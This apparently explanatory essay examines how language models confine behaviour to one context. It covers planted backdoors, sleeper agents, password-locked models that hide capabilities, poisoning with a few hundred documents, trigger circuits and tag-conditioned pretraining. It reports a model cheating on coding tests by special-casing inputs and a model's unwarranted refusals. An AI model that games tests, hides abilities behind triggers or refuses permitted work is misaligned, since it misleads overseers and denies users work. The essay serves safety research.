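# Backdoors and conditional training as evidence that language models can confine a behaviour to one context

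## What context-gated behaviour is, and what an existence proof can show

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Companies can use the same model to answer questions in a chat window and to edit files and run tests inside a programming tool. A model that is courteous in chat, turns down harmful requests and disapproves of faking results sometimes cheats in the programming tool, for instance by adding a line of code that returns the expected answer for the exact input in a test. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found such a contrast in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose no shortcut in 200 written dilemmas about work but cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks.

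One explanation is that the model has a single disposition, roughly to take whatever route earns the score, which shows only where there is an opportunity. A conversation about ethics, for example, contains no test suite to game. Ozer and Nti borrow a version of this idea from criminology. Routine activity theory holds that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, so an offender who never meets a target looks law-abiding. The rival explanation is that training has produced separate behaviours and that features of the input select among them, so file listings, tool descriptions and test output trigger a different way of working from a conversational question.

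The two accounts make different predictions about the same opportunity to cheat in a different setting. If the model has a single disposition to cheat, it should cheat in the same way when a chat user pastes in the same function and tests. If the setting selects the behaviour, the rate of cheating should change with the setting even though the task is the same. The accounts also differ on what a clean record in chat shows. If there is a single disposition, the record is weak evidence about the model's conduct anywhere else, because nothing in the chat gave it an opportunity to cheat. If the setting selects the behaviour, the record may be good evidence about chat and no evidence about the programming tool.

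Researchers can deliberately train a model to show a behaviour in only one context by writing a cue into its training data. Such models are the best-studied examples of context-gated behaviour.

### Policies, contexts and stages of training

A *policy* maps a model's input to the probabilities of what it does next. The term comes from reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applies it to language models, using the standard notation π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The *context* is everything in x, including the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), the format, the available tools and the earlier turns.

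A policy by definition has a separate set of probabilities for every context, so it need not behave the same way in all of them. A model that answers French questions in French and German ones in German already conditions on its input, as does any assistant with safety training. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, point out that a model cannot both refuse a request and fulfil it, and must therefore learn when to do each.

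*Context-gated behaviour* is behaviour that is common in one kind of context and rare or absent in others. Its *trigger* is the feature of the context that it depends on. A *backdoor* is a gated behaviour that someone deliberately planted through training data, and a *sleeper agent* is a language model that researchers have given a backdoor to test whether safety training removes it.

The programming tool in the puzzle is a *coding harness*, the software around a model that gives it files, tools, tests and instructions. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the loop a harness runs. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. If the response contains a tool request, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the history and sends everything back. The loop ends when a response contains no tool request. After a few rounds, the context is full of source code, command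 output and test results, and looks very little like a chat.

Models acquire their policies in stages. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue any document but does not reliably answer questions. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains it, still by next-token prediction, to imitate the answers in a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples.

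In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces several responses, each is scored, and the update raises the probability of those that scored well. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT pushes the model token by token towards one particular answer, while RLHF scores whole responses and also indicates which kinds to avoid. For programming tasks, the score usually comes from hidden tests that the code either passes or fails.

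In the formulation that *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* gives, RL looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and E is the average over responses that the policy itself produces. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it. The developer chooses the prompts. If no training prompt resembles a certain context, the formula puts no direct pressure on behaviour there, and what the model does in that context depends on how the training generalises. Preference scores mostly shape conversation, and test results shape work in repositories. A policy could end up polite in one and unscrupulous in the other without any stage of training having penalised the combination. That leaves room for gating,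 but it does not show that gating happens, since lessons from one kind of context often carry over to another.

*Reward hacking* is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Gui's list of known methods in programming includes modifying or deleting tests, special-casing test inputs and exiting early with a success status. When the score is computed from test results, these methods can earn the same score as a correct solution, so training reinforces them too.

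*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. In the best-known example, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then produced praise of Nazis and dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) use their title phrase, *Conditional misalignment*, for emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt resembles the bad training data. They compare it to a backdoor that the model picks up without anyone inserting it.

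### The trigger gap

The *trigger gap* puts a number on how strongly a behaviour depends on its trigger:

trigger gap = P(behaviour | trigger) − P(behaviour | no trigger)

Suppose developers train a model to insert a bug into its code whenever a request contains a certain trigger word. A tester runs 1,000 programming requests twice each, once with the trigger word and once without. The code contains a bug in 960 of the runs with the word and 10 of the runs without it. The rates are 96% and 1%, a gap of 95 percentage points.

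Neither rate is meaningful until the tester has specified the distribution from which the prompts come and a yes-or-no rule for what counts as the behaviour, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) sets out for misbehaviour in general. Both are easy to specify in the invented case but hard for behaviour that nobody planted, because the truth about the model is often unknown and other variables are difficult to control. One remedy is to use matched prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, then asked "How do I make a quick buck?" with and without "in the maritime industry" added.

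Results from the same paper show that the gap alone can also mislead. The behaviour here is a misaligned answer to a general question, and the trigger is a prompt that evokes programming.

| Model | Rate with trigger | Rate without trigger | Trigger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented backdoored model | 96% | 1% | 95 points |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code only | 65% | 20% | 45 points |
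| GPT-4o after fine-tuning on 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | 25.0% | below 0.4% | about 25 points |

Of the two real models, the one trained only on insecure code has the larger gap but is the worse example of gating. It misbehaves in a fifth of its answers without any trigger, so it has a general trait that programming cues strengthen. The model whose training data also included some ordinary chat has a gap little more than half as large, but it almost never misbehaves without the cue. Any report of a gap should therefore include the rates both with and without the cue.

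Showing that a rate is near zero takes a large sample. If a behaviour never appears in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. GPT-5.6 Sol never showed the behaviour in 200 dilemmas, so its true rate on dilemmas of that kind could still be 1.5%, and the result gives no statistical guarantee about any other kind.

A model cannot special-case tests in a chat that has none, so its special-casing rate there is zero by construction. Subtracting that zero from the rate in a harness can give a large trigger gap whether or not the model conditions on the harness. Ozer and Nti note a related weakness in their own comparison, which is that the dilemmas and the coding exercises were different tasks. To decide between the two explanations of the puzzle, a trigger gap would have to be measured on the same task, with the same chance to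 cheat, in both settings.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Discussions of backdoors often run together four claims:

1. A network can represent a gated policy.
2. Ordinary training tends to produce one.
3. Safety training leaves it in place.
4. A particular deployed model has one.

A planted backdoor directly proves that a network can represent a gated policy. If the invented model exists, then some setting of the network's weights produces a 95-point gap, and training on data written for the purpose can reach that setting. This is an existence proof, so one example is enough, and no number of models without a backdoor could overturn it.

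A claim about what ordinary training tends to produce is a claim about how often the training runs that developers actually carry out end in a gated policy. The backdoor experiment estimates the probability of a gated policy when somebody has written the trigger into the data. That probability may be close to 1, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about the probability when nobody has done so.

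Leaving aside gates that safety training itself creates, the claims combine roughly as a product:

P(deployed model has the gate) ≈ P(training produces it) × P(safety training leaves it | training produced it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety training fails to remove a gate in 80% of cases. If an experimenter plants the gate in every model, 80% of the finished models have it. If ordinary training produces the gate in 5% of runs, 4% of the finished models have it. An experimenter who plants backdoors guarantees that the gate is present before safety training, so even a very high survival rate is no reason to expect gates in ordinary models.

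Anthropic researchers made much the same distinction when they proposed building "model organisms", models made to exhibit a failure so that others can study it. In *Model organisms of misalignment* they write that the least realistic of these are "merely existence proofs", while the most realistic give evidence about how likely a failure is when developers are trying to avoid it. They hoped to judge how far off a failure is by how much unrealistic steering it takes to produce. One commenter proposed estimating an unwanted policy's initial odds from the effort needed to make it as likely as the wanted one, with more effort implying lower odds. Another doubted that such experiments can separate what a model is inclined to do from what its training has forced on it. Using effort as evidence seems sound within limits. A gate that forms from a handful of stray examples is a greater worry than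 one that takes thousands of purpose-written pairs, but neither count measures how often gates form in real pipelines.

Evidence for that frequency has to come from the kind of training data developers actually use, with no planted trigger, and preferably from several runs with and without the suspected cause. Murray and colleagues supply part of it. They found that Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 answers the question "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 13 as the right answer, apparently because something in the phrasing sets off a habit of rebuttal. In Tülu 3, a model whose developers have published its training data, they traced several failures of this type to accidental patterns in the fine-tuning examples. These are real gates that nobody intended. But they were found with an automated search that keeps whichever prompts produce the worst results, so its percentages do not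 estimate how often ordinary users encounter such failures. For Sonnet 4.5, for example, all 75 outputs that the search returned in the refusal category were unwarranted refusals. Gui argues that cheating in harnesses is a shortcut that models learn in training environments that leak the answer. This is also a claim about ordinary training, but Gui offers it as a position, since the study examines finished models and does not vary how they were trained.

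To show that safety training leaves a gate in place, researchers must measure the behaviour before and after that training with the trigger present both times. A fall in the rate without the trigger is not evidence about the gate. Dubiński and colleagues describe the 2024 sleeper-agents experiments as finding that triggered behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training, which is the right sort of evidence for planted backdoors. Applying the result to unplanned gates requires a further argument. *Three types of model organism*, a short essay on the uses of such models, classes sleeper agents as worst cases, built in the hope that they are strictly harder to fix than naturally occurring cases. If they are, a method that removes the planted behaviour should also remove a natural one, but a method that fails on the planted behaviour might still work on something less entrenched.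 The conclusions researchers can draw about a model organism's internals also depend on how they trained it, because some training recipes move a model further from its starting point than others, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism*.

Showing that a particular deployed model has a gate requires measuring that model. General findings help testers choose what to look for, but models differ. Ozer and Nti saw no cheating in 240 attempts by two Claude models on coding tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 103 times out of 120. A positive result is easier to establish than a negative one, because a large difference in behaviour between matched prompts with equal opportunity for it is enough. A negative result covers only the triggers that the tester tried, and Dubiński and colleagues warn that someone who does not know what was in the training data is unlikely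 to guess the right ones.

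## How training on paired examples produces a trigger-conditioned policy

The cleanest way to plant a backdoor is to include every request in the training set twice. One copy contains a trigger, such as a code word, and is paired with an answer that shows the backdoor behaviour (B). The other copy lacks the trigger and is paired with a normal answer (A). The examples without the trigger are called *contrast data*. Without them, a model could fit the training set perfectly by answering every request with B, whether or not the trigger was present.

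In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the target answer. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 0.5 gives 0.69 nats and 0.03 gives 3.5 nats. Training changes the network's weights in whatever direction lowers the average loss.

### The cost of ignoring the cue

Let q be the fraction of examples that carry the cue and demand B. A policy that ignores the cue gives B the same probability p in both copies of a request, so its average loss is

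−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = q, where it equals

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

A gated policy has one probability of B when the cue is present and another when it is absent. Training can push the first towards 1 and the second towards 0, and the loss then approaches zero. H(q) is therefore the part of the loss that the network can remove only by conditioning on the cue.

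If half the examples carry the cue, a policy that ignores it can do no better than choose between the two responses at random, with an average loss of 0.69 nats per example. In practice, q can be much smaller. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that mixed 3% triggered examples with 97% normal data. At q = 0.03, the lowest average loss without using the cue, H(q), is only 0.13 nats, because A is the correct response in 97% of examples. But the loss is 3.5 nats on each example with the cue, compared with 0.03 on each example without it.

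Training moves the model away from a policy that ignores the cue, even if that policy's average loss is low. Suppose the log-odds of the behaviour B are a + b·c, where c is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. The best policy that ignores the cue has b = 0. At that point, a small change in a barely affects the loss, but raising b lowers it at a rate of q(1 − q), where q is the share of examples that contain the cue. This rate is 0.25 for q = 0.5 and 0.029 for q = 0.03. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, will therefore strengthen the link between the cue and B, but more slowly when the cue is rare. This toy model assumes that some signal inside the network already differs between examples with and without the cue. A fixed string of words produces such a signal because it changes the input itself. If the network must first infer the cue, such as whether the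 user is an expert, the signal may not exist yet.

Real answers can run to hundreds of tokens, but a policy that ignores the cue incurs a loss of H(q) only once per answer, where A and B first diverge. After that, the earlier tokens of the target answer identify the behaviour, so the model can continue correctly without using the cue.

The figure also depends on the cue being the only difference between the two sets of requests. If every request with the cue were about medicine and every request without it were about cooking, the network could learn to use the topic instead of the cue. Using the same requests in both sets prevents this.

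This argument does not establish which feature of the cue the network will use, because any feature that separates the two sets of examples lowers the loss equally. Contrast data also may not be necessary for a model to learn to condition its behaviour on a trigger. When Saxena fine-tuned models only on harmful examples with a trigger, the models still misbehaved far less when the trigger was absent.

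### From image classifiers to password-locked models

The first well-known demonstration used image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) were concerned about companies that pay someone else to train their networks, so they built a backdoored classifier for handwritten digits and then one for U.S. street signs. Such a network has state-of-the-art accuracy on the customer's own training and validation images but misbehaves on inputs the attacker has chosen. The attacker need not sacrifice ordinary accuracy, for the reason given in the loss argument: a gated policy can fit both kinds of example at once. A customer who tests only ordinary images will therefore see nothing wrong.

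Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, applied the paired design to language models to test whether fine-tuning can bring out a capability that a model has but does not show. They trained models to solve problems well only when the prompt contains a password, so they knew that the models had the hidden capability.

The training set has two parts, with prompts from the same distribution. In one part, a password surrounds each prompt and a strong model supplies the target answer, while in the other there is no password and a much weaker model supplies it. For programming, a Deepseek model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor solutions of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia-1B unless it received the password. The other tasks were mathematics problems, critiques of faulty code, multiple-choice questions from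 the MMLU benchmark, and a toy task in which a model applies a chain of simple functions. In most tasks the strong answers came from a further-trained version of the same base model, so the locked model was capable of producing them and only had to learn how to answer badly and when.

In this design A and B can be the same, because a weak model sometimes gets the answer right. Suppose that half the prompts carry the password and that the weak answers are random picks from four options. A quarter of the weak answers then match the strong ones, so reading the password lowers the loss by 0.38 nats per question, instead of the 0.69 it would if they never matched. Greenblatt and colleagues got a more robust lock on MMLU when they used the correct answers as the strong targets instead of a fine-tuned model's answers. We would expect this from the arithmetic, since errors in the strong answers make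 the two sets of targets more alike.

In another variant, each domain had its own password, so the model had to check whether the password matched the kind of problem. These locks worked less well, with models scoring too high without the password and too low with it, especially when the domains were hard to tell apart, as with mathematics problems sorted only by difficulty. A model can confine a behaviour to one context only as well as it can distinguish that context from others. The cue can also be a difference in format between the two kinds of example. Greenblatt and colleagues built locks of this kind, which responded to unlocking attempts in much the same way as the password locks.

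Fine-tuning on good answers, without the password, unlocked the models. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and in some cases unlocking one capability also unlocked capabilities behind different passwords. These results are easier to explain if the locked models kept the strong behaviour intact and learned a shallow mechanism for selecting when to use it than if each password relied on a separate, deeply rooted mechanism.

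The selector may be thinner when it forms later in training. On the toy task, small networks that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as networks that learned it in later fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model can hard-code a simple condition, whereas capabilities that models hide for other reasons may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. *The Elicitation Game* runs the same kind of test on models with password-protected capabilities and introduces a new method of training them.

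### How many examples the gate needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a few triggered examples can affect a model trained on an enormous dataset. Such examples might have no effect, because the average pressure to read a cue shrinks as the cue gets rarer. The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. In each poisoned document, nonsense followed a trigger phrase. The billions of tokens of ordinary text served as contrast data. After training, the researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

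The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

If the share of tokens is a rough estimate of q, the smaller of those figures gives an H(q) of about 0.00002 nats, far too little to notice in the average loss. But the saving for each triggered example, H(q)/q, rises as q falls, from 1.4 nats at q = 0.5 to 4.5 nats at q = 0.03 and about 14 nats at this share. Adding clean text makes the trigger rarer but gives no evidence against the triggered behaviour, because none of that text shows the trigger followed by an ordinary continuation. This may partly explain why the number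 of examples matters more than their share. Souly and colleagues suggest a different reason, that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

Souly and colleagues also resumed training a half-trained model, Pythia-6.9B, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, the success rate was about the same whether their share was 0.1% or as high as 5%. The model needed more poisoned examples when a single batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues tentatively suggested that this was because the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates. That fits the toy model above, in which the link between cue and behaviour grows step by step. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch.

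Their fine-tuning experiment comes closest to the paired design. The training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, contained harmful questions with a trigger and compliant answers, an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger and with refusals, and harmless instructions. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well the backdoor worked, and the models still refused when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar-looking phrase. The results were similar for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

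This result is weaker evidence than the pretraining one. The two sets of harmful questions were always the same size, so for a policy that ignored the trigger, q on harmful questions would have been 0.5 regardless of how much harmless material was included. In pretraining, however, the contrast data itself grew with the model.

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) cites a benchmark of eight attack strategies in which 15 to 100 examples could be enough. Souly and colleagues also taught simple behaviours, and they leave open whether more complex ones, such as malicious actions by an agent in particular contexts, would take more data. For unplanned gates, their finding means that a pattern is not harmless just because it makes up a tiny share of the training data.

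### Where the trigger acts inside the network

Three studies from Inria, a French research institute, examine how a trained network carries out the conditional rule in Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and three others make it continue in German, with success rates of up to 99%. The evidence is therefore limited to language switching in one model family, studied by one group.

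A language model of this type processes text in layers. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from one token position to another, and an MLP block transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total at that position, the *residual stream*, which the model converts into next-token probabilities after the last layer. The researchers use *activation patching* to find which components contribute to the triggered behaviour. They run the model on a text with the trigger and on the same text with the trigger corrupted or replaced, copy one component's activity from the first run into the second, and measure how far the output moves back towards the triggered behaviour.

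Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found that a representation of the trigger forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model and found that attention heads in layers 3 to 7, out of 32, gather information about the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the text. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20 to 25%, so the model has no single trigger detector.

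The detector also responds to more than the exact phrase the developers planted. Rearranging the three words left the success rate at 96% or more, except for a complete reversal, which lowered it to 70%. Shuffling the word fragments reduced the share of prompts that made French more likely than English from 98% to 12%. The loss argument plausibly explains the tolerance for reordered words. If the training text never contains the three words in another order, a network that ignores their order fits the data as well as one that checks it.

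After layer 7, the signal stays at the last position and is hard to detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the network's activity whether a text was French or English. The probes classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers. The signal was still present, because overwriting the activity at that one position, in any layer they tested, removed about 95% or more of the effect. Overwriting could also make the output incoherent. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one that ordinarily separates French from English. Their evidence for this is weaker, since the ordinary direction is poorly defined in many of those layers. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words, and this step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

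Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger works partly through components the model already used for language. They ranked attention heads by their importance for the trigger and, separately, by their importance for continuing a text already in French or German. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same, depending on the model and language, where chance would produce almost no overlap. Like the ease of unlocking password-locked models, this suggests that a model can learn a trigger with little training when it already has both behaviours and only needs to connect a cue to one of them. However, the overlap is partial, and disabling the shared heads hurt the prediction of German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, possibly because French is a default for them. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits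 in the same way.

Recognising a trigger and producing the behaviour involve different parts of the network. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a model's activity as a small number of active *features* from a large dictionary. They scored each feature on how well it separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and from plain requests for translation. They then removed features from the model's activity on triggered prompts to see whether it stopped switching language, and added features on prompts without a trigger to see whether it started.

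In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, some features in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream identified the French trigger perfectly or almost perfectly. Only those in the residual stream were useful for controlling whether the model switched to French. Removing selected residual-stream features cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them made the model continue 89% of untriggered prompts in French. One attention feature identified the trigger without error, but adding it produced French in only 1% of cases, and removing the candidate attention features had no effect. An auditor could therefore use that feature to detect the trigger but not to disable the backdoor.

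Features near the end of the network only reflect an output that earlier layers have already determined. Removing the French-related features from the final layer slightly increased the rate of French, from 71% to 77%.

For German, removing features could cut the rate of switching from 92% to zero, but adding trigger-related features almost never caused a switch. Antoun and colleagues suspect this is because the training data contained little German. However, adding a feature from autoencoders that had never processed the trigger text made the model switch to German on 93% of untriggered prompts. The model can therefore produce German without the trigger, and the earlier failures may reflect which features the researchers chose to add.

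In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features responded to both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers that allowed a comparison. The 1-billion-parameter model had no such features in 10 layers. Antoun and colleagues infer that the larger model has a partly shared component for detecting triggers and separate features that route the output to one language or the other.

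## Conditional pretraining: tags that separate wanted from unwanted text

Developers can also improve a model's behaviour by making it depend on context. Web text contains insults, private addresses and badly written code, and a model that learns to predict such text also learns to produce it. Deleting such text before training shrinks the dataset and gives the model little experience of what it should avoid. *Conditional pretraining* keeps the text but labels it with quality tags, so that developers can later use a tag to choose the kind of text the model produces.

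Early results were modest. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of how often models produce offensive language, toxicity tags worked less well than further training on non-toxic text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues had more success in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), using tags throughout pretraining. Their tags worked substantially better in front of each sentence or line than in front of whole documents.

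### From scores to tags

The method begins with a program that scores every segment of the training text, where a segment is a sentence of prose or a line of code. If the score R(xⁱ) of segment xⁱ is at or above a threshold t, the segment gets a "good" tag in front of it, and otherwise it gets a "bad" tag. Each tag is a new entry in the model's vocabulary. Training then uses the ordinary next-token loss on the tagged text. For a document with segments x¹ to xⁿ and tags c¹ to cⁿ, this means maximising

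log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

which is a sum of two terms for each segment:

log π(cⁱ | earlier text and tags) + log π(xⁱ | cⁱ, earlier text and tags)

As with paired examples, the second term produces the gate because the model can predict a segment better if it uses the tag. The first term trains the model to predict which tag comes next, so a trained model can also write tags. To generate text, Korbak and colleagues start with a good tag and set the probability of the bad tag to zero, so the model cannot write a bad tag and switch itself to unwanted text between sentences.

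They tried the method on three tasks:

| Task | Program that scores the text | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic language | Detoxify, a classifier of rude or threatening comments | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public collection |
| Avoiding personal information | Scrubadub, a detector of names, addresses, card numbers and the like | 1.95 million documents from the Pile |
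| Following Python's style guide, PEP8 | pycodestyle, a style checker | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub |

For personal information and code style, one detected violation was enough for a bad tag. Every model had 124 million parameters and was trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, which is very small by current standards.

### Results against filtering and later fine-tuning

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 unprompted samples from each model and scored them. On the toxicity task, the average score was 0.0141 for a model with standard pretraining and 0.0011 for one with tags, about 13 times lower. The score was still falling when training ended. The same programs tagged the training text and scored the samples, so these figures would not include any unwanted text the programs overlook.

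Filtering also worked well. The filtered models trained only on documents with a high enough average score and repeated them to reach the same number of tokens. They produced the fewest style violations in code, but tagging did better on toxicity and personal information. Filtering also reduced general ability more than tagging did on two of the three tasks, as measured by how far the model's output distribution was from that of a much larger model. The tagged models nearly matched standard ones on tests of language understanding but did worse on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

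To compare tags with later correction, Korbak and colleagues took standard models that were 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and used feedback only for the remaining tokens. The personal information score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. Even a tenth of pretraining is far more training than developers usually do in fine-tuning.

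The models that received feedback earlier also received more of it, so this comparison does not separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. The models that started later were also at a disadvantage because introducing the new tags made a model worse for about 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter fine-tuning run.

A filtered model and a tagged model can get similar scores for different reasons. The filtered model has seen less of the unwanted text, while the tagged model has seen all of it and was trained to predict it after the bad tag. A low score after the good tag therefore does not show that the tagged model has lost the ability to produce unwanted text. The network contains two policies, π(x | good) and π(x | bad), and a single token determines which one it uses.

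Later work supports keeping unwanted text in the data, even without tags. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, made later attempts to reduce a one-billion-parameter model's toxicity more effective. This worked best when the posts made up about 10% of the pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared a model pretrained only on the safest web text with one pretrained on unfiltered text. After both models received the same safety training and were then fine-tuned on mathematics, the first complied with 43.8% of harmful requests and the second with 38.8%.

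### The bad tag and the missing tag

Working out a tagged model's trigger gap takes results for both tags, but Korbak and colleagues' main results cover only the good tag. The nearest comparison of a good tag with a bad one comes from Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their tag was the address of the website that each document came from. They put it before every document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. They then gave a 1.6-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with different addresses in front, and measured the percentage of correct answers:

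| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The two addresses differ most on CommonsenseQA, by 7.3 points, mostly because the trivia site's address raised accuracy. The 4chan address lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.9 points. Accuracy on quiz questions is weak evidence of how offensive the model would be after the 4chan address. Gao and colleagues tested toxicity with a good tag, the address of English Wikipedia. With that tag, the average toxicity score was several times lower than that of a standard model with no address.

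Gao and colleagues invented a suitable web address for each of ten tests, such as a quiz site for general knowledge. Adding these addresses raised average accuracy from 56.7% to 57.2% in the model trained with addresses, and from 55.7% to 55.8% in a standard model. A model trained with tags can respond to the meaning of a tag that was never in its training data, although half a point is a small effect and each result comes from a single training run.

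Source tags can also make pretraining more efficient. Gao and colleagues' model matched the average accuracy of a standard model trained on 50% more data. Random strings worked as well as web addresses, as long as they grouped documents by source. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found this benefit only with fine-grained tags, so a plain good-or-bad label would probably improve control but not efficiency. Developers have also adopted the technique for large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model with 11 billion active parameters, describes placing the content type, language, domain and source before each training example.

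When the tag is missing, the model has to infer the kind of text from everything else in the context. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

where f is the kind of text and the sum runs over all the kinds. In their example, a corpus mixes Wikipedia with the discussion site Reddit. A few sentences in the style of Reddit raise the probability of that source, and the model continues accordingly. With two tags, an untagged prompt should produce a mixture of the good and bad policies, weighted by what the prompt suggests. Korbak and colleagues' models had another option. Since 99% of the sentences in their training data began with a tag, a model that received none would probably write one first and then continue to match.

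A model trained only on tagged text does worse when the tags are missing. When Gao and colleagues put an address before every training document and then tested the model without one, its average accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 55.7% for standard pretraining. On ARC-Challenge, the figures were 28.8% and 42.7%. Leaving the address out for the last 10% of training raised the average to 56.7%. Korbak and colleagues had left 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved general ability with a negligible increase in unwanted text.

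Experiments on artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) suggest that the losses arise partly because training puts less pressure on a model to learn to infer a text's source when a tag always supplies it. Models trained with tags were worse at inferring the hidden source from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer.

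### Hostile prompts after the good tag

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether hostile prompts could override the good tag. The target model's input always began with the good tag, and the model was still blocked from generating the bad tag. Another language model, InstructGPT, wrote prompts likely to draw out unwanted text. The researchers scored each prompt by the target model's responses, then gave InstructGPT the most successful ones as examples and asked for more, repeating this for ten rounds.

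Tags made the models more robust but not safe. After ten rounds, the tagged models' scores on toxicity and personal information were up to ten times lower than standard models' scores. The tagged model took ten rounds to reach the personal information score that a model with tags only in fine-tuning reached after one. But the tagged models' scores rose with every round and showed no clear sign of levelling off.

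This weakness may come partly from how the tags entered the training data. In ordinary text, one insult often follows another, so the earlier words already carry much of the information in the tag. The tag then does less to lower the loss, and training puts less pressure on the network to use it. Many of the successful prompts were also insults placed after a good tag, a combination almost absent from training because a sentence that opened with an insult would normally have had a bad tag. The tag and the prompt therefore gave the network conflicting evidence about what should come next.

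Castillo and colleagues designed their models to rely more on the tag. They split the training documents into segments and splice segments together, so the earlier text is a poorer guide to what follows. They replace the two tags with 844 features, each described in words, that specify what the next segment should or should not contain. A separate part of the network processes these features, and the part that generates text receives the result but cannot change it, so a prompt cannot overwrite the control signal. They report that their three-billion-parameter model withstood optimised hostile prompts that defeated other ways of steering comparable models. A smaller model also did better than a conventional one of the same size and training recipe, so differences in training data are less likely to explain the result.

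### Whether the tag still works after further training

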